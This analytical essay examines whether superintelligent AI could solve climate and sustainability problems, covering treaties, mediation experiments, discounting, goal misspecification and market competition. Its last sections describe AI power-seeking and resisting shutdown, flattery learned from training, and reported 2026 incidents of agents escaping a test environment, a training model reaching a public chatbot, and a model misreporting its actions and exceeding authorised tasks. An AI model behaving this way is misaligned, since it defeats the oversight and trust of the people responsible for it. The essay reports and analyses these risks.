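Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, doubts that a lack of good policies is holding people back. In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Friedman (2026) imagines the first conversation with a superintelligence in 2035, after people have spent $15 trillion building it. They ask how to live longer and more prosperous lives, and it tells them to stop emitting carbon. When they ask how, it replies that they have had the plan since the early 2020s, that the plan requires more than $6 trillion of investment a year, and that it is only reading their own research back to them. Friedman concludes that climate change is a "willpower problem" rather than an information problem.

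The dialogue is funny and largely fair, but nobody in it asks the Oracle how to get a carbon tax through the United States Senate. Friedman himself recommends a carbon tax and a better electricity grid, which he admits American politics makes difficult, so his advice has the same weakness as the Oracle's. Even a tax that passes may not last. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014 after two years, and Canada dropped its charge on consumers' fuel in 2025, although it had been returning most of the money to households.

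Governments can fail to act even when each of them is thinking clearly, so "willpower" may also be the wrong word. Suppose there are 100 equal countries, and each one that acts loses 1 unit but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.05 units. A country that acts alone has a net loss of 0.95. If all 100 act, each gains 5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 4.

| Other countries that act | Result for a country that acts | Result for a country that doesn't |
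|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.55 | 2.50 |
| 99 | 4.00 | 4.95 |

In every row, a country does better by 0.95 if it leaves the work to others. All 100 therefore do nothing and get 0, when each could have had 4 if all had acted. This is a collective-action problem, and a superintelligence that explained it perfectly to every government would change nothing, because the payoffs would stay the same. Governments might even be a little less likely to act, if some hadn't noticed how much they could gain by not acting.

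Real countries are less alike. China, the United States, India and the European Union produce more than half of the world's emissions, so each gets back a larger share of the benefit of its own cuts. Some actions also have local benefits. Closing a coal plant cleans the air nearby, and if that is worth 0.96 to the country, acting becomes the better choice whatever the others do. If an invention cut the cost of acting from 1 to just under 0.05, every country would act without a treaty.

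### Treaties that enforce themselves

A machine more capable than Friedman's Oracle might change the incentives by designing a better treaty. There is no world police force to punish a country that breaks a treaty, so the treaty itself has to make compliance worthwhile. The economist Scott Barrett worked out in the 1990s how hard this is, and his reasoning can be applied to the 100 countries.

If *k* countries sign and act, each signatory gets 0.05*k* − 1. This is negative when *k* is below 20, so a group that small would give up. With 21 members, each gains 0.05, but a member that left would gain 1, because the remaining 20 would still have no reason to stop. Members therefore leave until there are 20, when one more departure would end the treaty. The 20 break even and the other 80 countries gain 1 each without acting, so the world gains 80 out of a possible 400.

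The treaty could instead take effect only if all 100 countries sign. Each country then chooses between gaining 4 and gaining nothing, so it signs. But the threat to abandon the treaty if one country refuses isn't believable. The other 99 would still gain 3.95 each by going ahead, and the one that refused would gain 4.95. Countries would expect this and wait for others to sign.

Trade penalties work better. Suppose each member imposes a tariff that costs each outsider 0.02. A country facing tariffs from 48 members would lose 0.96, more than the 0.95 it saves by not acting. No member would therefore gain by leaving a club of 49, and everyone else would want to join. Members of a smaller club would do better to leave, so the treaty should come into force only after 49 countries have signed. The Paris Agreement had a similar rule but no tariffs.

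None of this takes superhuman intelligence. William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" with tariffs in 2015, and since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. The tariffs would also hurt the countries that impose them, and outsiders might retaliate. A superhuman system could help with details such as estimating the emissions from making a particular steel beam, or identifying which 49 countries would be easiest to persuade. It could also search through millions of possible treaties for one that enough governments would prefer to no treaty.

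The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs, had several of these features. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, and rich members later helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Monitoring also helped enforce the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

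AI could make that kind of detective work inexpensive, but somebody has to act on the results. UNEP runs a service that uses AI to find large methane leaks in satellite images and alerts the governments and companies responsible. By late 2024 it had sent about 1,200 alerts and received a substantive reply to about 1 percent of them. The reply rate rose to about 12 percent the following year, but a reply doesn't necessarily mean the leak was fixed.

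Mediation has a limit that intelligence alone cannot remove. Suppose one country would pay another to leave a forest standing. Each privately knows its own price and has a reason to misstate it. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no voluntary bargaining procedure, whoever mediates, can get two such parties to agree whenever both would gain, unless an outsider puts in money. A superhuman mediator could get around this only by making the prices less secret, for instance by estimating the timber's value from satellite data.

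### Experiments with mediators and negotiators

The best-known test of AI mediation comes from Google DeepMind. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published a series of experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. In small groups, each member wrote an opinion on a divisive political question, and a language model called the Habermas Machine drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

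People preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the result was similar when the researchers repeated the procedure with an assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. But the human mediators were ordinary participants paid a bonus for doing well, so the result doesn't show that the machine can beat professionals. The groups also only had to agree on a paragraph; they didn't have to carry out a decision, such as closing a coal mine, or explain it to the people affected.

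Another DeepMind team, led by Kevin McKee, tested cooperation with real money in groups of sixteen players. Players could pay to benefit their neighbours in a network, and an AI "social planner" suggested which links to make or break. By the end, 77.7 percent of choices were cooperative, compared with 42.8 percent in networks that stayed fixed. The planner increased cooperation partly by moving selfish players into small, very cooperative neighbourhoods. Diplomats can rearrange trade links in a similar way, but all countries would still share the same atmosphere.

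In other experiments, AI systems themselves negotiate. In 2022 Tianyu Zhang and colleagues built RICE-N, a simulated world of 27 regions, each run by an AI agent that learns by trial and error. The agents trade, invest and bargain over how much to cut emissions. In the basic version, the program blocks any region from cutting less than it has promised. This makes RICE-N useful for comparing agreements, but it leaves out the reason agreements fail, which is that parties can break their promises.

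In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, five copies of a language model shared a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they talked, then each chose how much to catch, and nothing enforced their promises. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes, so the copies could take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 each. Most models emptied the lake or failed at similar tasks with pasture and pollution. Even the best model sustained the resource for the full year in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The models did much better when prompted to ask what would happen if everyone did the same.

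In 2025 Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated the main experiments and confirmed that large models did better than small ones. In their runs, only the small models needed the extra prompt to sustain the lake. All these models are now well behind the best, so their failures are weak evidence about what a superhuman system could do. The successes are weak evidence too, since five copies of one program may trust each other more easily than China and the United States do.

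An experiment suggests a case in which better knowledge would change incentives. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each student could pay up to €4 a round into a fund to prevent climate change. If the group raised €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone faced a fixed probability of losing that money. When the probability was 90 percent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 percent one group did, and at 10 percent none did. The students' choices were reasonable, because paying a fair share left a student with €20, while paying nothing in a group that failed was worth €4 on average when the risk was 90 percent, but €36 when it was 10 percent.

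A threshold changes the problem because one country's effort may decide whether everyone is safe. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a similar game with groups of ten. Groups usually avoided the threshold when they knew exactly where it was, but almost always crossed it when they knew only a range, because each member could hope that the others' efforts would be enough. If a superhuman system could determine precisely how much warming would destroy an ice sheet, and governments believed it, cooperation might become much easier. Unfortunately, the exact location of a tipping point is among the hardest things to determine from existing evidence.

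A machine might also help by holding people to their own decisions. Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) had people play a version of Milinski's game through artificial agents, which they chose beforehand and couldn't overrule during play. Groups that delegated cooperated more and reached the target more often than groups that played for themselves. The agents were very simple programs, so the improvement probably came from the commitment. Putting a machine in charge of the all-or-nothing treaty could likewise make it believable that the whole agreement would end if one country refused. But 100 governments would first have to give up the power to stop the machine, and each would still gain most if the other 99 went ahead while it stayed out.

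## What should the system be told to sustain?

Governments that put a machine in charge of a treaty would have to tell it the treaty's purpose. The goal premise is that someone can tell a machine the purpose of sustainability in general.

### Four questions

Being sustainable is not the same as being good. Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a sprinter, who runs at an unsustainable speed without doing anything wrong. They argue that anyone who wants to make sustainability a goal has to say what should last, why, for how long, and how much effort it deserves.

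Asking why something should be sustained separates things that are valuable for their own sake from things that are valuable for what they lead to. In Owe and Baum's example, sunlight is valuable because it makes electricity, electricity because it runs AI systems, and AI systems because they help people enjoy their lives, which may be valuable for its own sake. A planner would need to know which things are ends, because it might replace anything that is only a means. If a forest matters only because it holds the soil on a hillside, a good retaining wall can replace it. Some species could die out with little effect on people, so a planner that valued only human welfare would have little reason to save them.

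Researchers who write about AI and sustainability rarely answer these questions. In September 2021 Owe and Baum went through the first 200 results of two Google Scholar searches and found 82 relevant publications. Of these, 56 valued only people for their own sake, 10 also valued other species or ecosystems, and 16 were too vague to classify. Seven mentioned "future generations", one covered 1990 to 2028, and the other 74 gave no time scale. None said how much effort sustainability deserved. One publication never defined "sustainability" but applied the word to innovation, growth, investment and "competitive advantages".

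Owe and Baum skimmed most of the publications, and many more have appeared since. They also found that 11 of 84 official sets of ethical principles for AI mentioned sustainability, and that none of those 11 specified a degree of effort either.

They would value some nonhuman things for their own sake, although the two disagree about which. They would also give a person living in the year 22021 the same weight as one living in 2021, because people choosing fair rules without knowing when they would live would not favour one century over another. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so anything meant to last longer will have to leave the planet.

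Owe and Baum also treat sustainability as a minimum standard and would rather aim for the best possible long-term future. A society that lived forever on just enough food, clothing and shelter would satisfy the Brundtland report, which refers only to needs. Owe and Baum think that for now both goals require much the same thing, getting civilisation through threats such as global warming, pandemics and nuclear war. Later the goals diverge, because keeping Earth's life going requires only a small settlement in space at some point, whereas the best future would mean expanding sooner and filling the universe with whatever is valuable.

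The higher goal makes a mistake about values much more serious. People could still pursue other things if a planner's minimum were slightly wrong, but they would have no room to do so if it filled the universe with the wrong thing.

### Whales and the discount rate

Even when a goal is narrow and exact, the most important decision can depend on a single number. The Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed this in the 1970s with models of fishing and whaling. Conrad and Smith, in *Non-Spatial and Spatial Models in Bioeconomics*, recount that economists in the 1950s blamed overfishing on open access, which lets anyone fish and so creates a collective-action problem. Those economists reasoned that a sole owner would take later catches into account, but Clark found that a sole owner might also wipe out the whales. A planner in charge of all the whales would be in the same position.

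Suppose the sea holds *K* whales when nobody hunts them, and a very small population grows at a rate *r* a year. Growth slows as whales compete for food, so a population of *x* whales gains

*rx*(1 − *x*/*K*)

whales a year. Whalers can catch that many every year without reducing the population. Let *K* be 400,000 and *r* be 5 percent, and assume that a whale always fetches the same price and costs nothing to catch. The owner's discount rate, *d*, is the rate at which later income loses value, and here it is also the interest that money earns in the bank.

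An owner who starts with 400,000 whales can kill all but *x* of them at once and bank the money. From then on, the yearly income, counted in whales, is

*d*(*K* − *x*) + *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*).

The first part is interest and the second is the yearly catch. Income is highest when one more whale in the sea would add exactly as much as one more whale's worth of money in the bank. That happens when *r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*) = *d*, which gives

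*x* = (*K*/2)(1 − *d*/*r*).

If *d* is at least *r*, the best number of whales is zero. Lozada (2019) derives the same condition in *Notes on Fisheries Economics*, using a more general method based on Clark's textbook.

| Discount rate | Whales kept | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 160,000 | 4,800 |
| 3 percent | 80,000 | 3,200 |
| 5 percent or more | 0 | 0 |

At 3 percent interest, the owner kills 320,000 whales and earns interest worth 9,600 whales a year. The annual catch adds 3,200, bringing the total to 12,800. Killing every whale would bring in only 12,000 a year. At 5 percent, killing them all brings in 20,000 a year, and any whale left alive reduces the total.

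A flawless planner could therefore preserve the whales or exterminate them, depending on one number in its instructions. Cherfas, a journalist who reported on the International Whaling Commission, couldn't understand why whalers were destroying their own livelihood until he read Clark's work. He sums up Clark's explanation as "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea".

The model leaves out the cost of hunting. This cost usually helps the whales, because the last few in an ocean are hard to find. Sinn (1982) argued that once such costs are included, even a species that breeds very slowly should survive. But they protect the whales only if catching the last ones costs more than they are worth. Lozada shows that otherwise no population can last under such an owner once the discount rate is more than twice the growth rate, which here means above 10 percent. Cropper (1988), in *A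 Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, adds that some species need a minimum number of animals to survive. If few enough are left, killing the rest can be most profitable at any discount rate.

Whaling costs might have been reason enough for a regulator to preserve the bowhead whale in the eastern Arctic. *Saving the whales* (2004), a study of early Dutch whaling there, found that a regulator interested only in profit could have preserved the species and made the whalers richer, at least under the usual assumptions of fishery models. The study later questions those assumptions.

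Clark's owner also values living whales only for future harvest. Conrad (1987) dropped this assumption in a model of Arctic bowheads, in which native hunters benefit both from the whales they kill and from those in the sea. The best population then ranged from about 4,000 to 13,500, depending on the discount rate and the weight given to living whales. Counting living whales makes the goal more humane, but someone then has to choose that weight as well as the discount rate.

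### Stern and Nordhaus

Economists have had much the same dispute about the climate. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern called for deep cuts in emissions straight away. The American economist William Nordhaus wanted governments to start gently and tighten their policies over time. Much of the disagreement came from a formula that both men accepted:

*d* = *ρ* + *ηg*.

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and *ρ* is a discount applied to the future only because it comes later.

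| | *ρ* | *η* | *g* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1 percent | 1 | 1.3 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Nordhaus | 1.5 percent | 2 | 2 percent | 5.5 percent |

At Stern's rate, it is worth paying about $250 billion now to prevent a trillion dollars of damage a century from now. At Nordhaus's rate, it is worth paying less than $5 billion. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own climate model, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold. With Stern's rate, Clark's owner would keep 144,000 whales, and with Nordhaus's rate none. (Neither economist recommended this.)

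Stern thought that the date of a person's birth shouldn't affect how much they count, a view close to Owe and Baum's principle of equality across time. His 0.1 percent allows only for the chance that humanity will die out. Nordhaus replied that a discount rate should match the returns people demand on their investments. If a dollar put into schools or factories would leave later generations better off than a dollar spent on cutting emissions, he didn't think cutting emissions was the kinder choice.

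A superhuman system could help with parts of this dispute. It might forecast *g* better than economists do, or find investments with higher returns. But *ρ* is harder, because markets show how much people discount their own later income, not how much they ought to discount someone else's. Experts also disagree about the discount rate. In a survey of about 200 economists that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, preferred long-term rates ran from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent. A system using the median rate would keep 120,000 whales, compared with 200,000 at 0 percent and none at 10 percent.

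Future tastes also matter, because a rising price offsets the discount rate in Lozada's general formula. If whales became 2 percent more valuable every year, an owner using Nordhaus's 5.5 percent rate would behave as if it were 3.5 percent and keep 60,000 whales. The planner would therefore have to predict how much people will value whales, whether alive or as meat.

Strong sustainability can avoid relying on the discount rate. A government could forbid the planner to let the population fall below 100,000, whatever the interest rate. The government would have to choose such a minimum for every good that has no substitute, and these minimums might conflict, since land that grows food for people can't also be a forest.

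### Targets that leave something out

Giving the system a single environmental target could be dangerous, even if the target is clear. If it were told to make the level of carbon dioxide in the air as low as possible, and succeeded, it would freeze the world and starve the people in it, because the lowest possible level is far below the healthiest one. The air held about 280 parts per million before industrialization and holds about 430 now. During the last ice age it held about 180, and in experiments many plants, including relatives of today's crops, grow only about half as well at that level. At around 50 parts per million, plants such as wheat and rice can't grow at all.

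Setting a target level instead of asking for a minimum would avoid the ice but not every disaster. In a 2019 article in *The New York Times*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. A target for yearly emissions has similar faults. Lockdowns cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 5 percent in 2020, and a system with no other instructions might impose more of them to meet its target.

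In these cases the system does exactly what people told it to do, and the trouble comes from what the target omits. Suppose a country has 100 units of land, which it can use for forest or farms, and tells its planner to store as much carbon as possible. The best plan has 100 units of forest and no farms, because the target gives no weight to food. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that, under fairly broad conditions, if a goal leaves out some of the things people care about, and all of those things draw on the same limited resources, pursuing the goal hard enough eventually makes people worse off.

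Weaker systems already have this problem. Pérez-Ortiz describes an audit of Twitter, now X, whose software chooses posts that people are likely to click on or reply to. The software favoured angry posts and posts hostile to other groups, and users didn't prefer the political posts it picked for them.

People already exploit bad targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate treaty, chemical factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas they produced as waste. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that plants in Russia had started producing more of this waste once they could earn credits for destroying it. A superhuman planner would probably find many more loopholes than the plants' operators did.

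As people often reply, a superintelligence would probably be too clever to misunderstand them so badly. Even today's chatbots can explain why nobody wants an ice age. But understanding what people meant helps only if the system's goal is to do what they meant. And most people haven't decided what they want for many of the choices sustainability involves, such as how many whales to keep.

### What people would want on reflection

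In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the system should work out the goal, rather than have people write it themselves. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act on those predictions where they agreed. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". Bostrom suggested a milder form of the same idea, in which people could ask a superintelligence what they would have thought after careful reflection.

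The main attraction is that the system wouldn't be limited to its makers' values. Planners in 1850 might well have told a machine to secure the supply of whale oil for lamps, though on reflection they might have realised that they wanted light.

One objection is that reflection may not bring people closer together. Suppose a valley could hold farms, a forest or a reservoir, and three groups of equal size have thought about the choice as carefully as anyone could. Farmers want farms most, then forest, then the reservoir. Townspeople want the reservoir, then farms, then forest. Conservationists want forest, then the reservoir, then farms. Two of the three groups prefer farms to forest, two prefer forest to the reservoir, and two prefer the reservoir to farms. Whatever the system chooses, a majority would prefer something else. It could weigh how strongly each group feels, but then someone has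 to decide how to compare a farmer's disappointment with a conservationist's.

The result may also depend on how the system carries out the reflection. A person who hears the case for whaling before the case against it might end up with different views from someone who hears them in the opposite order. Giving people more facts is fairly uncontroversial, but making them "wiser" requires an idea of wisdom, which the designers would have to supply.

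Someone must also decide whose reflection counts. People not yet born have no views to extrapolate, and the plan will affect what they come to want. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the "shifting baseline". Each generation of fisheries scientists tends to treat the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal, so the standard declines as the stocks do. People who grew up with no whales might not miss them, and a system that had exterminated the whales could then correctly report that everyone was content. The whales' own preferences would count only if someone decided to include them.

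Russell has proposed a less ambitious machine, which would begin unsure of what people want, learn from their behaviour and ask when in doubt. A planner that didn't know whether people liked forests would have a reason to check before replacing one with a reservoir. This would prevent many of the worst mistakes. But people's behaviour is an awkward guide to sustainability, because it has put the planet under so much pressure.

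People could also do the reflecting themselves. Owe and Baum discuss Goertzel's "AI nanny", which would protect humanity while people decided what to do next. They warn that a badly designed nanny could cause a global catastrophe. The nanny would also need a goal of its own, perhaps to keep options open. It would then have to protect the whales until people decided.

Reflection seems better suited to setting minimums than to finding the best possible future. However long people thought about it, nearly all of them would reject a plan that froze the planet, but they would probably still disagree about whether to keep 80,000 whales or 160,000.

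### When competition sets the goal

All these proposals assume that the people who build a system decide what it pursues. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) argues that competition between companies could determine this instead. In its thought experiment, engineers already know how to give a system the goal they intend. Governments mainly support markets without interfering in them, and companies gradually leave their decisions to superintelligent software.

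Pueyo starts from the observation that companies grow mostly by reinvesting what they earn. A company that keeps more of its earnings will therefore grow faster than its rivals and come to make up more of the economy, whether or not anyone wanted this. He compares the process to natural selection. For all companies together, retained earnings are

*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*.

*F* is the value of what the companies produce from natural resources, labour and capital. *L* is the amount of labour and *w* is the wage. *K* is now capital, including intelligent machines; *i* is what companies pay its owners, and *δ* is the rate at which it wears out. *g* is now taxes. Competition favours companies that raise *F* and cut the other terms, and superintelligent software would be very good at both.

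Pueyo then considers who would lose, starting with workers. Companies would replace them wherever machines cost less and would pay the rest just enough to live and work. Some people might keep their jobs because human bodies are made of common materials that nature recycles, while machines need scarce metals. Better advertising could also make people so eager to buy things that they would accept longer hours.

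Managers would be replaced next, since software would make better decisions. Even the owners would lose out, because paying them leaves a company less to reinvest. Suppose two companies start out equal and each earns 10 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays its owners 2 percent and grows at 8 percent. After a century, the company that pays its owners makes up about 14 percent of the two companies' combined size, and after two centuries, 2.5 percent. Pueyo expects that companies would eventually belong to other companies or to nobody.

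With no wages beyond subsistence and no profits for people, companies would sell mainly to one another. They would build machines to make more machines, and Pueyo says this "would serve no purpose". Even extremely efficient production could disrupt ecosystems everywhere through the rebound effect. With enough energy, companies could recover scattered minerals or make substitutes for overfished species, but the waste heat would itself eventually warm the planet.

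Bostrom has suggested that in a vastly richer economy, even a tiny share would make people rich. Pueyo replies that this depends on what the economy produces. If most of the growth is in online services and food stays scarce, companies could outbid people for the land needed to grow it, and someone with a millionth of the economy might still be unable to afford food.

The whale example shows why a good goal might not survive competition. If one company told its planner to keep 160,000 whales and another killed its whales and earned 5 percent interest on the proceeds, the second would have more to invest. Over time it could buy the first company and its whales.

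Pueyo's scenario removes nearly all political limits on companies, but real governments have imposed some. They banned CFCs and capped sulphur dioxide, and the companies affected are mostly still in business. Owners have also kept more control than they have in his scenario. In 2024 the large American companies in the S&P 500 index paid their shareholders more than $1.5 trillion in dividends and buybacks. Pueyo would answer that automation may weaken the control of both governments and owners, and he doubts that a few regulations could restrain a mass of evolving companies for long. He calls the uncertainty vast and doesn't claim to be making a forecast. His argument is most useful as a warning that even if every machine had the goal its maker intended, the combined result might be one that nobody wanted.

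Pueyo finds some hope in the idea that if the richest people would lose as much as everyone else, they have a reason to support change. The change he wants is "degrowth", a smaller economy that shares more and consumes less. Under one scheme he favours, companies would publish scores for their social and environmental performance, and customers and governments would favour those that scored well, so selection would reward different behaviour. It is unclear how many rich people his argument would persuade, since most of them don't expect the companies they own to get rid of them.

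### Earth alignment, economic alignment and growth

Two recent proposals address the purposes AI serves as well as the instructions people give it. In 2025, Owen Gaffney and colleagues proposed an "Earth alignment" principle in the journal *Nature Sustainability*. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* lists its three criteria. First, AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption within the planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it. Second, people everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, without power becoming concentrated. Third, AI should support social trust and reliable information. Gaffney and colleagues want governments to label systems that clearly threaten the Earth's stability as "high" or "unacceptable" risks, and companies to report their AI's environmental and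 social effects.

These criteria would work better as a test for regulators than as a goal for a planner, because they rule out some bad uses of AI but don't rank the good ones. A cheap AI service for poor farmers might improve access while using water that a river needs, and a planner would have to know which mattered more.

O'Neill and colleagues (2026) think the economy itself has the wrong goal. They call this the "economic alignment problem" and cite Pueyo as a forerunner. They argue that companies competing for profit in an economy devoted to growth will build AI that pursues growth, however carefully engineers align each system with its owner. They want countries to treat AI as a shared resource, with non-profit laboratories or an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

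O'Neill and colleagues would also replace optimising with "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any of them to the extreme. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut". Its inner edge is the least that people need, including food, health and education, and its outer edge is the planetary boundaries. A planner would try to keep everyone between the two. They find it harder to imagine such a system turning everything into paperclips than one told to maximise the size of the economy.

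They are probably right about the paperclips, because a goal with a lower and an upper limit leaves out less than a single target does. But a satisficing planner could still end up optimising. If told to make sure that everyone stays in the doughnut, it might use ever more resources to raise its certainty from 99.9 percent to 99.99. The standards may also be impossible to meet all at once. In an earlier study of about 150 countries, O'Neill and others found none that met its people's basic needs at a sustainable level of resource use. If a planner could not satisfy every standard by 2035, someone would have to tell it which to miss first.

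Supporters of growth think this approach would give up the best means of solving the problem. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everything good comes from growth and that people should push both intelligence and energy toward infinity. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expects AI to bring "radical abundance", in which people would no longer have to fight over resources.

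A more careful version of this case is that growth has lifted billions of people out of poverty, and that rich countries can better afford clean rivers and sea walls. Some have also cut emissions while growing. Between 1990 and 2022, Britain halved the greenhouse gases released within its borders while its economy grew by nearly 80 percent. Part of that fall came from importing more goods, but emissions fell even when economists include those from making the imports.

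The economist Branko Milanovic objects to stopping growth on arithmetical grounds. The world's yearly output is roughly $24,000 a person, adjusted for price differences, compared with more than $80,000 in the United States. If total output stayed fixed, poor countries could get richer only if Americans became much poorer, which American voters would be unlikely to choose. O'Neill and colleagues partly avoid the objection because they criticise the pursuit of growth only in wealthy countries, but people there would still have to agree to give it up.

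Expectations about growth also affect the discount rate. Nordhaus reaches 5.5 percent partly by assuming that people will get 2 percent richer every year. With no growth his rate would be 1.5 percent, and at that rate Clark's owner would keep 140,000 whales instead of none. The more confident a planner is that later generations will be rich, the less it will save for them. This is reasonable only if money can replace what the planner uses up.

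The two sides could agree on environmental caps. A government that favours growth could still put firm caps on carbon dioxide, nitrogen and the whale catch, and let the economy grow as fast as it can within them. O'Neill and colleagues also recommend caps, though they doubt that much growth would be possible under them. A planner could work under such caps without knowing which side was right.

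## Could people rely on its guidance?

A government could set firm caps for carbon dioxide and nitrogen and give them to a superhuman system as its goal. Suppose the system replies with a plan to turn 100,000 hectares of drained peat farmland back into marsh and keep it wet for fifty years. This could go wrong in three ways. The system may be mistaken, perhaps about how much methane the marsh would give off. It may be pursuing something other than the caps, such as high ratings from the ministry that runs it. Or it may be right, but the ministry can't tell and rejects the plan, so the drained peat keeps rotting.

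The ministry sees the same confidently worded document in every case, but the remedies differ. If the system is mistaken, better data would help. If it has the wrong aim, it might only use the data to pursue that aim more efficiently. If it is right and nobody can tell, people need evidence they can check for themselves.

Turning down advice that is usually right can be sensible. If a plan gains 10 when the system is right and loses 100 when it is wrong, and the system is right nine times out of ten, the average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 per plan. A ministry would do better to ignore the system unless it could find out which plans were bad.

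### Clever systems with the wrong aims

A sufficiently intelligent system could see what is good and still not do it, because the same knowledge can serve many ends. A hydrologist who understands a river well enough to prevent a flood could also cause one. Some philosophers hold that anyone who fully understood a moral truth would want to act on it. That may be true of people, but it need not be true of an AI. A chess program doesn't lose on purpose to cheer up a sad child, however well it plays, and even a system that understood the child perfectly would need some reason to care.

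Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes how unwanted aims can arise. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. People write to further their own goals, so the model picks up patterns that reflect those goals. Developers then train it by trial and error, which makes behaviour that scores well more likely. Part of the score depends on people's approval, and people often prefer flattery to the truth. A ministry that hoped to keep its farmland might therefore receive a report that supports keeping it, whether or not that is the best choice. Bengio adds that words such as "seek" are shorthand. A system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, whether or not it is conscious, much as a plant seeks sunlight.

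Many different aims also give a system a reason to gain power. Imagine ten possible futures, only one of which can come about if people switch the system off. If each future is equally likely to be the one that best fits the system's goal, there is a nine in ten chance that the goal gives it a reason to stay on. Money, computers and influence are likewise useful because they let the system bring about more futures. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a broad class of simplified decision problems. Developers don't choose goals at random, so these odds are weak evidence about a goal that someone has chosen carefully. But the example shows that a system could resist being switched off without valuing power for its own sake. A system with the goal of restoring marshes, for instance, could resist because it wouldn't be able to restore them if the next government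 switched it off.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues from six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
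| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He calls such figures subjective and highly unstable; doubling the third probability, for example, doubles the result. He is also careful about the popular comparison in which people are to superintelligence as chimpanzees are to people. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the systems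 they build.

Several sceptics reject the claim that intelligence leads to power-seeking. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that the urge to dominate came from evolution, which machines have not been through, and Steven Pinker has made a similar case. Their objection works well against science fiction films, but it is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that a plan work better with more control. As Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Pinker also expects engineers to test a system before they trust it with anything important.

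Eric Drexler thinks superhuman ability could come from many separate services, each with a limited task, so that no single system has a long-term plan to protect. That would suit a research tool, but a planner needs a long-term plan. Ben Garfinkel objects that older arguments about AI risk imagined a system that became highly intelligent before it was given a goal. In practice, training shapes abilities and goals together, so bad goals should appear in weaker systems, while people can still correct them.

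### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a swarm of agents, programs that can take actions on their own. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, the agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because they had inferred that it might hold material related to the test. Amodei said that similar but smaller incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company.

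On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training and supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A system that thought 100 times faster than a person could do more than ten days of human thinking in two and a half hours.

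OpenAI had planned to release a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but withheld it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says the model had improved in one respect, because it was less likely to stop before a task was finished. It adds that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the balance between persistence and obedience as difficult.

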